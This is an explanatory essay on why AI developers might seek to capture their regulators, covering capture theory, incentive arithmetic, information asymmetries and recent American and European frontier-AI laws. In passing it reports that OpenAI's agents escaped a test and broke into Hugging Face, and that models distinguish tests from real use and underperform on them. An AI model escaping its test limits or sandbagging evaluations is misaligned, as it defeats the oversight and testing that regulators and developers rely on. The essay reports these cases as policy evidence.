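# Why AI developers might want to capture their regulators: information asymmetries and incentives to shape AI rules

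## What regulatory capture means and which AI rules are at stake

Regulatory capture is a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. The idea came from studies of railways, airlines, trucking and banking, in which scholars noticed that agencies meant to restrain an industry often ended up protecting it. In debates about artificial intelligence, some people now use the term to criticise companies that ask for licences and safety tests, which could keep smaller rivals out of the market, while others use it to criticise companies that ask for weak rules or none.

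Most of the argument concerns frontier developers, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known, and they keep the trained parameters of their leading models private. Technology platforms such as Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power and build AI into their existing products. Chipmakers, above all Nvidia, sell the hardware. Start-ups mostly build on other firms' models or train smaller ones. Developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, release trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. A rule can help one of these groups and hurt another, so the industry seldom has a single position on it.

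### An outcome and a cause

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest study of capture in AI policy. It defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence.

Lobbying by itself is therefore weak evidence of capture. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. But officials who write rules for a new technology need to hear from people who understand it, and a company that talks a legislature out of an unworkable reporting duty may leave everyone better off. A bad rule is also weak evidence by itself, because legislatures make mistakes when they are rushed, lack the facts, or are under pressure from groups other than the regulated firms. These mistakes are not capture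 if the companies had no part in them.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) also requires intent, meaning that the industry must knowingly push a rule away from the public interest. Showing that firms profit from a rule is not enough, since they can also profit from a coincidence, an official's error, or a rule that serves the public too. Carpenter and Moss concede that this demanding standard of proof will miss some real cases, but they set it because they think false alarms are far more common. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefit of a regulation, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. Weak capture is therefore a reason to repair a rule but not to abolish it.

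California's SB 53, a safety and transparency law for frontier developers enacted in September 2025, is a test case for this definition. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. A year later, Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had broken into another company's systems. Governor Gavin Newsom had earlier vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, called SB 53's narrower coverage a mistake.

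This case involves both influence and an outcome that looks worse in hindsight, but so far it is only a plausible candidate for weak capture. Someone would still have to show that the lobbying caused this particular gap, since a governor might have preferred a narrow law anyway, and that the broader version would have served the public better after accounting for its costs.

The second of those tasks is hard because people disagree about what AI regulation is for. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The experts named 14 different public-interest goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how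 much influence it had. These views predate every American law described below, so they are more useful as a baseline than as an assessment of the current situation.

### Why industries often get the rules they want

The economic theory of capture starts with George Stigler of the University of Chicago. His paper *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and operates "primarily for its benefit". Many economists of the time assumed instead that governments regulate to correct market failures. Stigler treated regulation as a good with buyers and sellers. The state has the power to tax, forbid and otherwise coerce, which no firm has. Industries demand regulation because gaining some of this power can raise their profits. Political parties supply it in return for what they need to stay in office, which is votes and resources such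 as campaign money, help with fund-raising and jobs for party workers.

Stigler listed four things an industry might want from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, rules that hold back substitutes or help complementary products, and fixed prices. He used American oil import quotas to explain why industries often pass over cash. The quotas in force at the time cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, and refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But a cash subsidy would have attracted new refiners, and the existing ones would have had to share it with them. A barrier to entry keeps the gain with existing firms. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, controlled entry to the American airline business and had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

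Stigler's statistical evidence was weaker. He compared the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railways. Limits were looser where more farmers owned trucks, where railway hauls were long (trucks competed mainly on short ones) and where the roads were good. Those three variables accounted for about half the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks. He interpreted the pattern as the result of farmers and railways each getting what they could. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, relay an explanation that doesn't depend on either group's influence. Thinly populated states have long railway hauls and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have set much the same limits. The theory lasted despite this weak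 evidence, mostly because it is useful to ask who gains from a rule and what they did to get it.

It is still puzzling that refiners can get their way in a democracy, where consumers outnumber them. Stigler took much of his explanation from the economist Mancur Olson, who had analysed in 1965 why some groups act together and others do not. When a group wins a favourable law, every member benefits, including those who did nothing, so each would like the others to do the work. In a group of millions, one person's effort changes almost nothing and their share of the gain is tiny, so most people do nothing. But in a group of five firms, one firm's share may be large enough to justify paying for the whole effort. Voters' ignorance makes the imbalance worse, because a voter who stands to lose a few dollars has no good reason to spend an evening reading a bill, while a company with millions at risk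 employs people to read it.

Industry does not always win, although Stigler's theory, taken literally, predicts that it does. Stigler noted that the political process gives small firms more weight than the market does and lets outsiders take part in the industry's decisions. In 1976 his colleague Sam Peltzman formalized this correction in a model where an official wants political support from every side. Raising a regulated price gains support from producers and loses some from consumers, so the official stops when a further increase would lose more support than it gains. As Carrigan and Coglianese describe the result, the industry gets something but rarely everything it wants.

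Peltzman later gave an example from his own career, in an essay for Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues' collection *George Stigler 50 Years Later*. In 1970–71 he worked on a White House plan to let trucks and railways compete more freely. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, summoned the planners and told them to drop it, because most members of the House had truckers and a local branch of the truckers' union in their districts. The plan went no further. As president a few years later, Ford ordered his economists to make the same reform their highest priority, and within five years Congress had passed all of it. The truckers still opposed it, but inflation had made falling freight prices politically valuable, and the bankruptcy of a large railway had added its losses to the federal budget.

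Peltzman drew a second lesson that applies directly to AI. Industries often resist a new regulation, sometimes for years, and then have a large say in how it operates. Stigler's theory is weak at explaining why regulations are created and much better at explaining what happens to them afterwards.

### Too strict or too weak

In Stigler's examples, capture mostly means excessive regulation in the form of licences, quotas and price floors that protect established firms. Many commentators on AI still use the word only in that sense. The definition also covers the opposite case, since a firm that blocks or weakens a useful safety rule has also turned policy against the public. Moss and Carpenter argue in the conclusion to their 2014 volume that the older picture of incumbents buying barriers to entry has become less accurate as health, safety and environmental regulation has grown.

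A majority of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed also worried that industry would obtain weak AI rules or none. They pointed to attempts to widen the open-source exemption in the European Union's AI Act and to raise the threshold of computing power above which its stricter duties apply. Capture could still make some AI rules stricter while weakening others, and a single firm may want a strict rule on one subject and no rule on another.

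### What influence is worth to a firm

Whether a firm has a reason to seek influence depends on three quantities: how far its efforts would change the probability of a rule, what the rule is worth to the firm, and what the efforts cost. A firm gains from influence when

**change in probability × value of the rule to the firm > cost of influence**

The middle term is the firm's stake, which is also the most the firm would pay to change the decision for certain, since the stake is then multiplied by one. The costs include lobbyists' fees, executives' time, and any damage to the firm's reputation if the campaign becomes known.

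In an invented example, a legislature is considering a safety rule that would cost one developer $200 million over its lifetime, and the rule has a 60% chance of passing. A $5 million campaign of lobbying and advertising would lower that chance to 55%. This would save the developer an expected $10 million (0.05 × $200 million), twice what the campaign costs. The developer would break even if the campaign lowered the chance by only 2.5 percentage points.

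Suppose the rule would spare ten million people a harm worth $30 each, or $300 million in total. The rule would then be worth having, because it would prevent more harm than it would cost the developer. The campaign reduces the public's expected protection by 0.05 × $300 million, or $15 million, which is more than the firm gains. But each person's share of that loss is only $1.50, too little for most people to write to a legislator about.

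The same arithmetic shows when firms need to cooperate. Suppose five developers each have a $200 million stake and the campaign costs $15 million. Each firm would gain $10 million from it, so none will pay for it alone, although together they would gain $50 million. Olson's condition for one member to act alone is that its share of the group's gain exceeds the cost divided by that gain. Here the share is 0.2 and the ratio is 15/50, or 0.3, so the condition fails. At the original price of $5 million, the ratio is 0.1 and any one of the five would go ahead. At the higher price, they need a trade association that can collect $3 million from each and stop members from leaving the others to pay, which is feasible with five members but hardly ever with ten million.

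Peltzman's correction affects the first term. After a widely reported accident, voters are paying attention and legislators have more to lose by siding with the firm. If the same $5 million now shifts the probability by one percentage point instead of five, the firm's expected gain is $2 million, which is less than it would spend.

An incentive to influence a rule is not evidence of capture. If the rule in the example spared each person only $10 of harm, it would prevent $100 million of harm at a cost of $200 million, and a legislature would do better to reject it. The developer's campaign would be as profitable as before, but it would now help the public. The incentive also does not show that the firm acted on it, or why. No one, including the firm, directly observes the change in probability. The calculation can still rank situations, because an attempt at influence is more likely to be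 profitable when the stake is larger, the decision is closer or the channel of influence is cheaper.

A firm can also gain from a rule. If it expects the rule to burden its rivals more than itself, it has a reason to spend money on getting the rule passed. What a firm has at stake can also depend on information its regulator lacks. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews models in the tradition of Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole in which a firm profits from keeping such information from its regulator.

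### The rules now in play

California's SB 53 is the first American state law written specifically for frontier AI. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, sets up channels for reporting critical safety incidents, and protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Most of it took effect on 1 January 2026, with the rest following later, as reported in the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

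The law applies to models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only a few models exceeded that threshold when the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it. DeepSeek's latest models were not among them, although US government testing had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. From 2027, a state department must report each year on whether the thresholds still make sense, which reopens the question of which firms the law should cover. The law also relies on the companies it regulates. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which developers, who hold much of the technical expertise, are trusted to devise their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies get the power to check.

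New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", so she signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The amendments lowered the penalties and replaced thresholds based on computing costs with a $500 million revenue threshold, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

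New York and California now require the same safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but New York also creates an oversight office inside its Department of Financial Services. That office can write further rules, so part of what the statute will require in practice is still undecided, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a legal alert from the law firm Wiley. On Peltzman's account, industry usually has the most influence at this rule-writing stage. Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

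The European Union's AI Act goes further than the state laws. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess risks and report incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply.

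The US federal government has no comparable statute, but it does have a framework for access to new models before release. In June 2026 an executive order called for developers to give the government voluntary access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, argues that the result is licensing in practice. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026). Developers have a very large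 stake in this arrangement because a single decision can take their best product off the market, and outsiders can see little of how officials make that decision.

Federal law may yet displace the state laws, a process called pre-emption. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act would override state and local laws on the development of AI models for three years. The draft might block new California bills, but its sponsors had not formally introduced it when Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) described it in December 2026. A developer that dislikes the laws in California,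 New York and Illinois could lobby in Washington instead of in all three state capitals.

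## What AI developers know that regulators do not

Regulators learn most of what they know about a frontier model from the company that built it. This is an information asymmetry, meaning that the developer knows relevant facts that the regulator does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that developers know, for example, what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose along the way and how the model performed in their own tests, but keep much of this to themselves.

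### Withheld, hard to interpret or unknown

A regulator may not know a fact because the developer has withheld it, because the regulator's staff lack the skill to interpret the evidence, or because nobody knows it yet. Disclosure duties and inspections can uncover withheld facts, and hiring specialists can help with difficult evidence. If nobody knows the fact, there is no asymmetry between developer and regulator. Only research can establish it, and developers legally required to report it before then would have to guess.

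All three problems can occur in a single document. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers write safety cases, as nuclear and aviation companies already do. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the paper's illustrative sketch, a developer argues that its model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The evidence includes expert advice on which capabilities would be dangerous, the results of tests for those capabilities, and the script that ran the tests.

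A developer might leave out the script, and a regulator that received it might have no staff who could tell whether the tests were hard enough. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, so no one can properly derive the one-in-ten-million figure.

A shortage of skill also affects how officials should write the rules. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices, and that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at prescribing them in detail. They therefore recommend starting with broad principles and close oversight, and urgently building up regulators' capacity. If regulators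 never build that capacity, developers will be left to decide what the principles mean.

Much about AI safety is unknown to developers and regulators alike. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). But this shared ignorance can turn into an information asymmetry, because developers run most of the experiments on their own unreleased models. They are usually the first to learn the answer to an open question, and they may keep it to themselves.

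### Six kinds of fact

Leading companies have more capable systems internally than the ones they offer to the public, according to Bengio and colleagues. If a company grants access, a government tester may learn what a new model can do shortly before its release. Customers can start finding out at release, but access may be limited at first. Anthropic initially let only about 40 organisations use its Mythos Preview model because of its hacking abilities, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Independent researchers who want to examine a model's internals usually have to wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. On cybersecurity tasks, the AI Security Institute found that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The full delay is longer because the company had the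 closed model before releasing it.

Anyone with access to a model can test a claim about its capabilities. But a reassuring result is weaker evidence than it seems, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and in some experiments they have underperformed on tests.

It is harder for outsiders to find out which systems a company runs internally, and what they do there, than to learn about its public products. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal versions often have fewer safeguards than public ones. Some comply with any request, and some can change experimental code, start training runs or call on other AI systems. Internal systems draw none of the user complaints, press coverage or researchers' tests that inform outsiders about public products. Outsiders may hear of an internal system only through a required report,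 a whistleblower or an accident, and they cannot verify what they hear without inspecting the company.

Developers also say little about their training data. This matters for safety as well as copyright, since experiments have shown that filtering the data can stop a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats. In practice, a regulator has to inspect the dataset or trust a summary, because checking a developer's account by retraining the model would be too expensive. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing at their recent rate.

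Safety test results usually become public when a model is released, if at all, and the developer has a large say in which ones do. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing risks, but these plans do not show how a particular model performed. Results are hard to check without details of the test. In red-teaming, where testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, the findings can depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they try and which tools the model can use. There is also no established way to check, before a model is released, the developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

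Incidents are easier to discover when they harm someone outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. About seven weeks later, in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), parliamentary committee chair Chi Onwurah was still asking the British government what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate. Governments can also hear about problems from another company. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took concerns about safety issues at Anthropic to the US Treasury secretary. Investigators can compare a developer's logs with a victim's, but a near miss inside a company has no victim, so they may have nothing to compare the developer's logs with.

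The cost of a safety measure is probably the hardest of these facts for an outsider to learn. To protect a powerful internal model from theft, for example, a developer might cut its computers off from the internet, install special hardware, monitor its employees and vet its suppliers. A regulator can estimate the price of the equipment and the salaries. But the measures also slow the company down, and the cost of that delay depends on what its rivals are doing and how good its unreleased model is. The developer can only estimate this cost too, but it has better information than anyone else, and a regulator can't find the figure by testing the model. A firm that opposes a rule may therefore be able to exaggerate what it would cost.

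### Legitimate reasons for secrecy

Bengio and colleagues accept that developers have legitimate reasons to limit what they disclose about training data: protecting intellectual property, staying competitive and keeping models secure. They add that secrecy can also hide problematic practices, such as training on copyrighted or unlicensed material. Outsiders cannot tell which of these motives lies behind a developer's secrecy.

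These are stronger reasons against publishing information than against disclosing it confidentially to a regulator. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data, and drug companies submit detailed trial protocols before they begin testing on people. Neither arrangement requires a firm to tell its competitors everything. However, Kwon and Casper note that information given to an AI regulator could leak through a security breach or become public under transparency laws. The security risk is more serious, because someone could steal a copy of a model's parameters from a government office. A regulator would need secure premises and vetted staff, or would have to inspect at the company.

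### The jurisdiction problem

An agency normally works out whether an activity falls within its authority, then demands information, assesses compliance and enforces the rules. Kwon and Casper found that this sequence fails for systems that a company uses only internally. Whether a law covers such a system can depend on how much computing power went into training it, what it can do and how the company uses it. The regulator does not have these facts and cannot demand them until it can show that the law applies.

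The problem is clearest in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would let federal evaluators request a developer's code, training data and model parameters, but they would first have to know which developers to ask. The bill's ban on deployment without compliance applies only when a developer makes a system available outside the company. A developer could fail in its duty to take part in the evaluation programme and use a powerful model internally for years without anyone outside noticing.

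California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act reduce this problem by requiring large developers to report information without being asked. The version of the RAISE Act that Kwon and Casper analysed in January 2026, before the final amendments, would also have required developers to register with the state before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there, and to renew every two years. California has no such register. But that version of the RAISE Act lacked California's whistleblower protections, and employees may be the only reliable source on what happens inside a company.

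| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act (January 2026 text) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular information on internal models | Confidential summaries of risk assessments every quarter | Confidential summaries of risk assessments every quarter | Mainly a high-level safety framework |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Serious incidents at any stage of a model's life |
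| Who decides when a changed model needs a new report | The developer, under criteria it publishes | The developer, under criteria it publishes | The developer, by judging whether the change undermines its earlier safety case |
| Access to underlying evidence | Summaries only, with no independent check | Summaries only, with no independent check | Further documents on request |

For now, identifying the developers is probably the easier part. Few companies can afford to train a model above California's threshold, and most of them are well known. The circular problem is more serious for individual systems, because a register of companies does not list the models each one runs. Both state laws require developers to review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word, so developers have considerable freedom to decide when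 ordinary research has become a use the law covers.

The developer can also decide what counts as a significant change. Suppose it assesses an internal model in January, then trains it further every day and connects it to new tools. By March the model may be much more capable. If each of these changes counts as minor under the developer's published criteria, the regulator hears nothing until the next quarterly summary, which will not include the test data.

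The European rules are harder to interpret. Developers who sign the code must assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but they only have to submit detailed reports on its capabilities and test results when they place it on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators will see little besides a company's general policies and its eventual accidents. But their analysis also allows a stricter reading. One of the AI Act's recitals treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, and the Act's definition of putting into service includes the developer's own use. No one has yet tested this interpretation.

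### How far government testing has narrowed the gap

Government testing institutes can reduce both kinds of asymmetry because they get access to models and employ people who understand them. By late 2026, they had improved governments' knowledge most for models close to release. Pre-release access reveals much less about a company's other internal systems, training data or costs.

The British and American institutes both date from November 2023. The American one is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models. That month it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for an administration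 that had put rapid innovation first.

The American centre does this work on $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That is about 3% of the $300 million a developer might spend on a single model, a figure within the range that Bengio and colleagues give. Testing a model costs much less than building one, so a regulator doesn't need to match a developer's spending, but it does have to compete for many of the same researchers. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to put the centre into law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, FedScoop reported. A House committee advanced the bill in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

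OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which is some evidence that not every developer wants its regulators to stay ignorant. But the centre's testing is voluntary, and a company could sincerely want the centre to be better funded and still oppose giving it the power to make companies submit to testing.

Britain has invested more. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for its institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, and has recruited top technical staff despite paying less than the private sector. The vulnerabilities suggest that outside testers can sometimes discover things the developer did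 not know.

But the British institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026, the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from it until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri take the episode as proof that the institute can no longer rely on privileged access. Its work depends on the goodwill of the companies and, as the episode showed, of the American government.

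The American centre has access but shares little of what it learns. By November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Officials had also asked it to report informally to a White House office. The government finalised its voluntary access framework in August but kept it secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A federal tester may therefore know a good deal about a new model while a state regulator, without recent federal results, still has only the developer's account.

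### What governments know that developers do not

Governments know more than AI developers about some subjects. To judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, an evaluator must know which steps are difficult and who is attempting them, and some of that information is classified. A developer can measure how well its model answers chemistry questions without knowing which answers would remove a real obstacle. In November 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, set up a taskforce called TRAINS to bring together experts on AI and national security from across the government (NIST, 2024).

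Governments can also see attacks on many different victims, while a developer mainly sees how people misuse its own products. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined, The Straits Times reported. And government agencies can learn about a model by using it. The US National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos Preview while Anthropic still restricted access to it.

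The people who enforce AI laws do not automatically get this knowledge. An intelligence agency may know which attackers are using a model, and the developer may know how the model performed in its safety tests, but the Californian official who reads the developer's quarterly summary may know neither.

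## How private information becomes profit worth protecting

A developer profits from knowing more than its regulator only if the regulator would treat it differently after learning the truth. In that case, the developer may earn an information rent, the extra profit a firm keeps because its regulator cannot see its true costs or capabilities.

The standard account of how firms protect this rent is a model in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, a working paper by Laffont and Tirole (1988) that the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* later published (Laffont and Tirole, 1991). Stigler had explained why an industry would want to buy favourable regulation. Laffont and Tirole added that a regulatory agency can sell its silence about things the legislature cannot find out for itself.

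### A firm, an agency and a legislature

The model describes a monopoly, such as an electricity company, that is either efficient or inefficient. An efficient firm starts with a lower cost per unit of output, and only the firm knows for certain which type it is. Either type can cut its costs further through effort, for example by reorganising its plants. The government collects the firm's revenue, reimburses its production costs and pays it something extra for the effort.

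The agency has the time and staff to investigate the firm, and it sometimes finds proof of the firm's type. It can hide this proof by saying that the investigation failed, but it cannot invent proof. Economists call such proof hard evidence.

The legislature decides how much to pay the firm and the agency. It sees the firm's final costs but can't tell whether low costs come from hard work or a lucky start, so it relies on the agency's report. Laffont and Tirole assume that the legislature wants what is best for society. They admit this is too simple, since interest groups lobby legislators too, but the assumption lets them study the agency's weakness on its own.

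### Deriving the rent

The firm starts with a cost per unit of β and lowers it through effort e, so its final unit cost is β − e. The two types' starting costs differ by Δβ. Effort costs the firm ψ(e), and each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before.

Suppose that the inefficient firm starts at $10 million per unit and the efficient firm at $9 million, so Δβ = 1, and that ψ(e) = e²/2, also in millions. The legislature wants even an inefficient firm to make an effort of 4, which would bring its unit cost down to $6 million. That effort costs the firm $8 million, so the legislature has to pay it $8 million. But an efficient firm could accept the same offer. It would reach a unit cost of $6 million with an effort of only 3, at a cost of $4.5 million, and keep the remaining $3.5 million. Since the legislature cannot tell the two types apart, any other contract it designs for the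 efficient firm must leave that firm at least as well off. In general, the efficient firm's information rent is

**Φ(e) = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δβ)**

Here e is the effort that the contract demands of an *inefficient* firm. The first term is what the legislature pays for that effort, and the second is what it costs an efficient firm to achieve the same result. An inefficient firm earns no rent, because posing as efficient would require more effort than the contract pays for.

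### The price of an honest report

If the agency proves that the firm is efficient, the legislature pays only for the effort the firm actually makes, and the rent disappears. In the example, the firm would lose $3.5 million from an honest report, so it would pay up to that amount to prevent one.

Favours to officials lose some of their value on the way. Cash bribes are risky, so a firm is more likely to hold out the prospect of a job, refrain from criticising the agency in public, or help politicians who have influence over it. Laffont and Tirole represent the loss with a parameter, here λ: a favour worth $1 to the agency costs the firm $(1 + λ). The most that the firm can offer is therefore worth Φ(e)/(1 + λ) to the agency, and the agency will tell the truth only if

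**reward for reporting the truth ≥ Φ(e) / (1 + λ)**

With λ = 0.4, the required reward is 3.5/1.4, or $2.5 million. The legislature can reduce this reward by demanding less effort from an inefficient firm (second row).

| Effort demanded of an inefficient firm | Payment for that effort ($m) | Cost to an efficient firm of the same result ($m) | Information rent ($m) | Reward that keeps the agency honest ($m) |
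|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | about 1.07 |

In Laffont and Tirole's model, the legislature's best policy is to reward the agency and demand less of the inefficient firm than it would if officials were incorruptible. Their main result is that the way to guard against capture is to reduce what firms have at stake.

The defence wastes money whenever the firm really is inefficient. Suppose such a firm produces four units. With an effort of 4, it spends $24 million on production and $8 million on effort, for a total of $32 million. With an effort of 2, the total is $34 million. The lower demand is worthwhile only if the firm is likely enough to be efficient. Suppose that raising $1 in tax costs society $1.30, roughly Laffont and Tirole's figure for the United States, and that the agency finds proof half the time. If there is an 80% chance that the firm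 is efficient, lowering the demand from 4 to 2 saves society an expected $0.41 million in the tax cost of rents and rewards, and wastes an expected $0.26 million. If the chance is 50%, it saves $0.26 million and wastes $0.65 million, so the legislature should make a smaller cut.

When the legislature follows the best policy, the agency reports honestly and no favours change hands, but the threat of capture still makes policy worse. Laffont and Tirole compare visible collusion to the tip of an iceberg, where the hidden part is all the rules that exist to prevent it. This makes the theory hard to check, because officials could be under heavy pressure or none when no favours are visible. The efficient firm also earns a smaller rent than it would if it could not influence the agency, so it would gain from a credible promise to leave officials alone.

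### Why it helps to want the legislature kept ignorant

In Stigler's market for regulation, the group willing to pay most tends to win. Laffont and Tirole found that the group's aims also matter. In their model, the agency's only power is to withhold evidence, so it has nothing to offer a group that would benefit from disclosure.

They illustrate this with people who live near a polluting factory. Suppose first that pollution rises with output. A legislature unsure of the firm's costs demands less effort, which raises unit costs and lowers output. The residents therefore gain when the agency hides proof that the firm is inefficient, and this gives them influence over policy. Now suppose that output is fixed and the firm must install pollution-reducing equipment. Uncertainty about costs leads to less equipment, so the residents now want the legislature to be well informed. But they have no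 influence over the agency in this case, no matter how much they would pay.

In the first case, the firm and the residents both benefit from ignorance, and the firm's rent rises when the residents are better organised. That result holds only if the government cannot do without the firm's output.

In AI policy, a developer that wants to hide how cheaply it could make its models safer has an advantage because it wants officials to stay uninformed. A campaign group that wants the developer to do more safety work needs officials to know the true cost, as do the residents who want equipment installed. A group that wants fewer models released might also gain from officials' ignorance, if uninformed officials approve fewer of them.

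### Hidden safety costs

A developer's cost of meeting a safety standard is the private information that most closely matches the hidden type in the model. Suppose a low-cost developer could meet a strict standard for $40 million, while a high-cost developer would need $100 million. The regulator wants to apply the strict standard to the low-cost developer but fears that it would drive the high-cost developer out of business. It therefore allows high-cost developers to meet a weaker standard, which costs them $40 million and would cost a low-cost developer $16 million.

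A low-cost developer that passes as high-cost saves $24 million, and this saving is its information rent. With λ = 0.4, it could offer officials who had proof of its true costs favours worth up to about $17 million, which is more than the American testing centre's annual budget. No government will pay an official $17 million for an unwelcome finding, so in practice governments have to rely mostly on making favours harder to pass or reducing the amount the developer has at stake.

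The regulator could reduce the stake by conceding less. If the weaker standard cost a low-cost developer $30 million, the rent would fall to $10 million, though a truly high-cost developer would then have to spend $75 million. A single standard for everyone would eliminate the rent. Laffont and Tirole similarly concluded that if two groups of customers cost almost the same to serve, the legislature does better to charge them the same price than to rely on a claim about which group is cheaper. A single standard would still give both developers a reason to lobby over how strict it is, but they would have to persuade the people who write the rule, since hiding their costs from an inspector would no longer help them.

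A government can also refuse to make any concession. In the model, if the legislature can manage without an inefficient firm, it offers a contract that only an efficient firm would accept, so an efficient firm that pretends to be inefficient loses the business. Under the same approach, a government would not let an AI developer release its model if the developer said it could not afford to meet the standard. The public would lose a useful product whenever the developer was telling the truth, and a government that saw its leading developers as indispensable might not carry out the threat. The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's two models lasted less than three weeks.

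### Rules without price controls or payments

In Laffont and Tirole's model, the government sets the firm's prices, reimburses its costs and pays it for effort. Governments do not regulate frontier developers this way, so the model's predictions about prices and contracts do not apply to AI. Developers can still earn an information rent, because leniency can be worth as much to them as a payment. Two newer models that do not include capture also give some support to the advice to shrink the stake.

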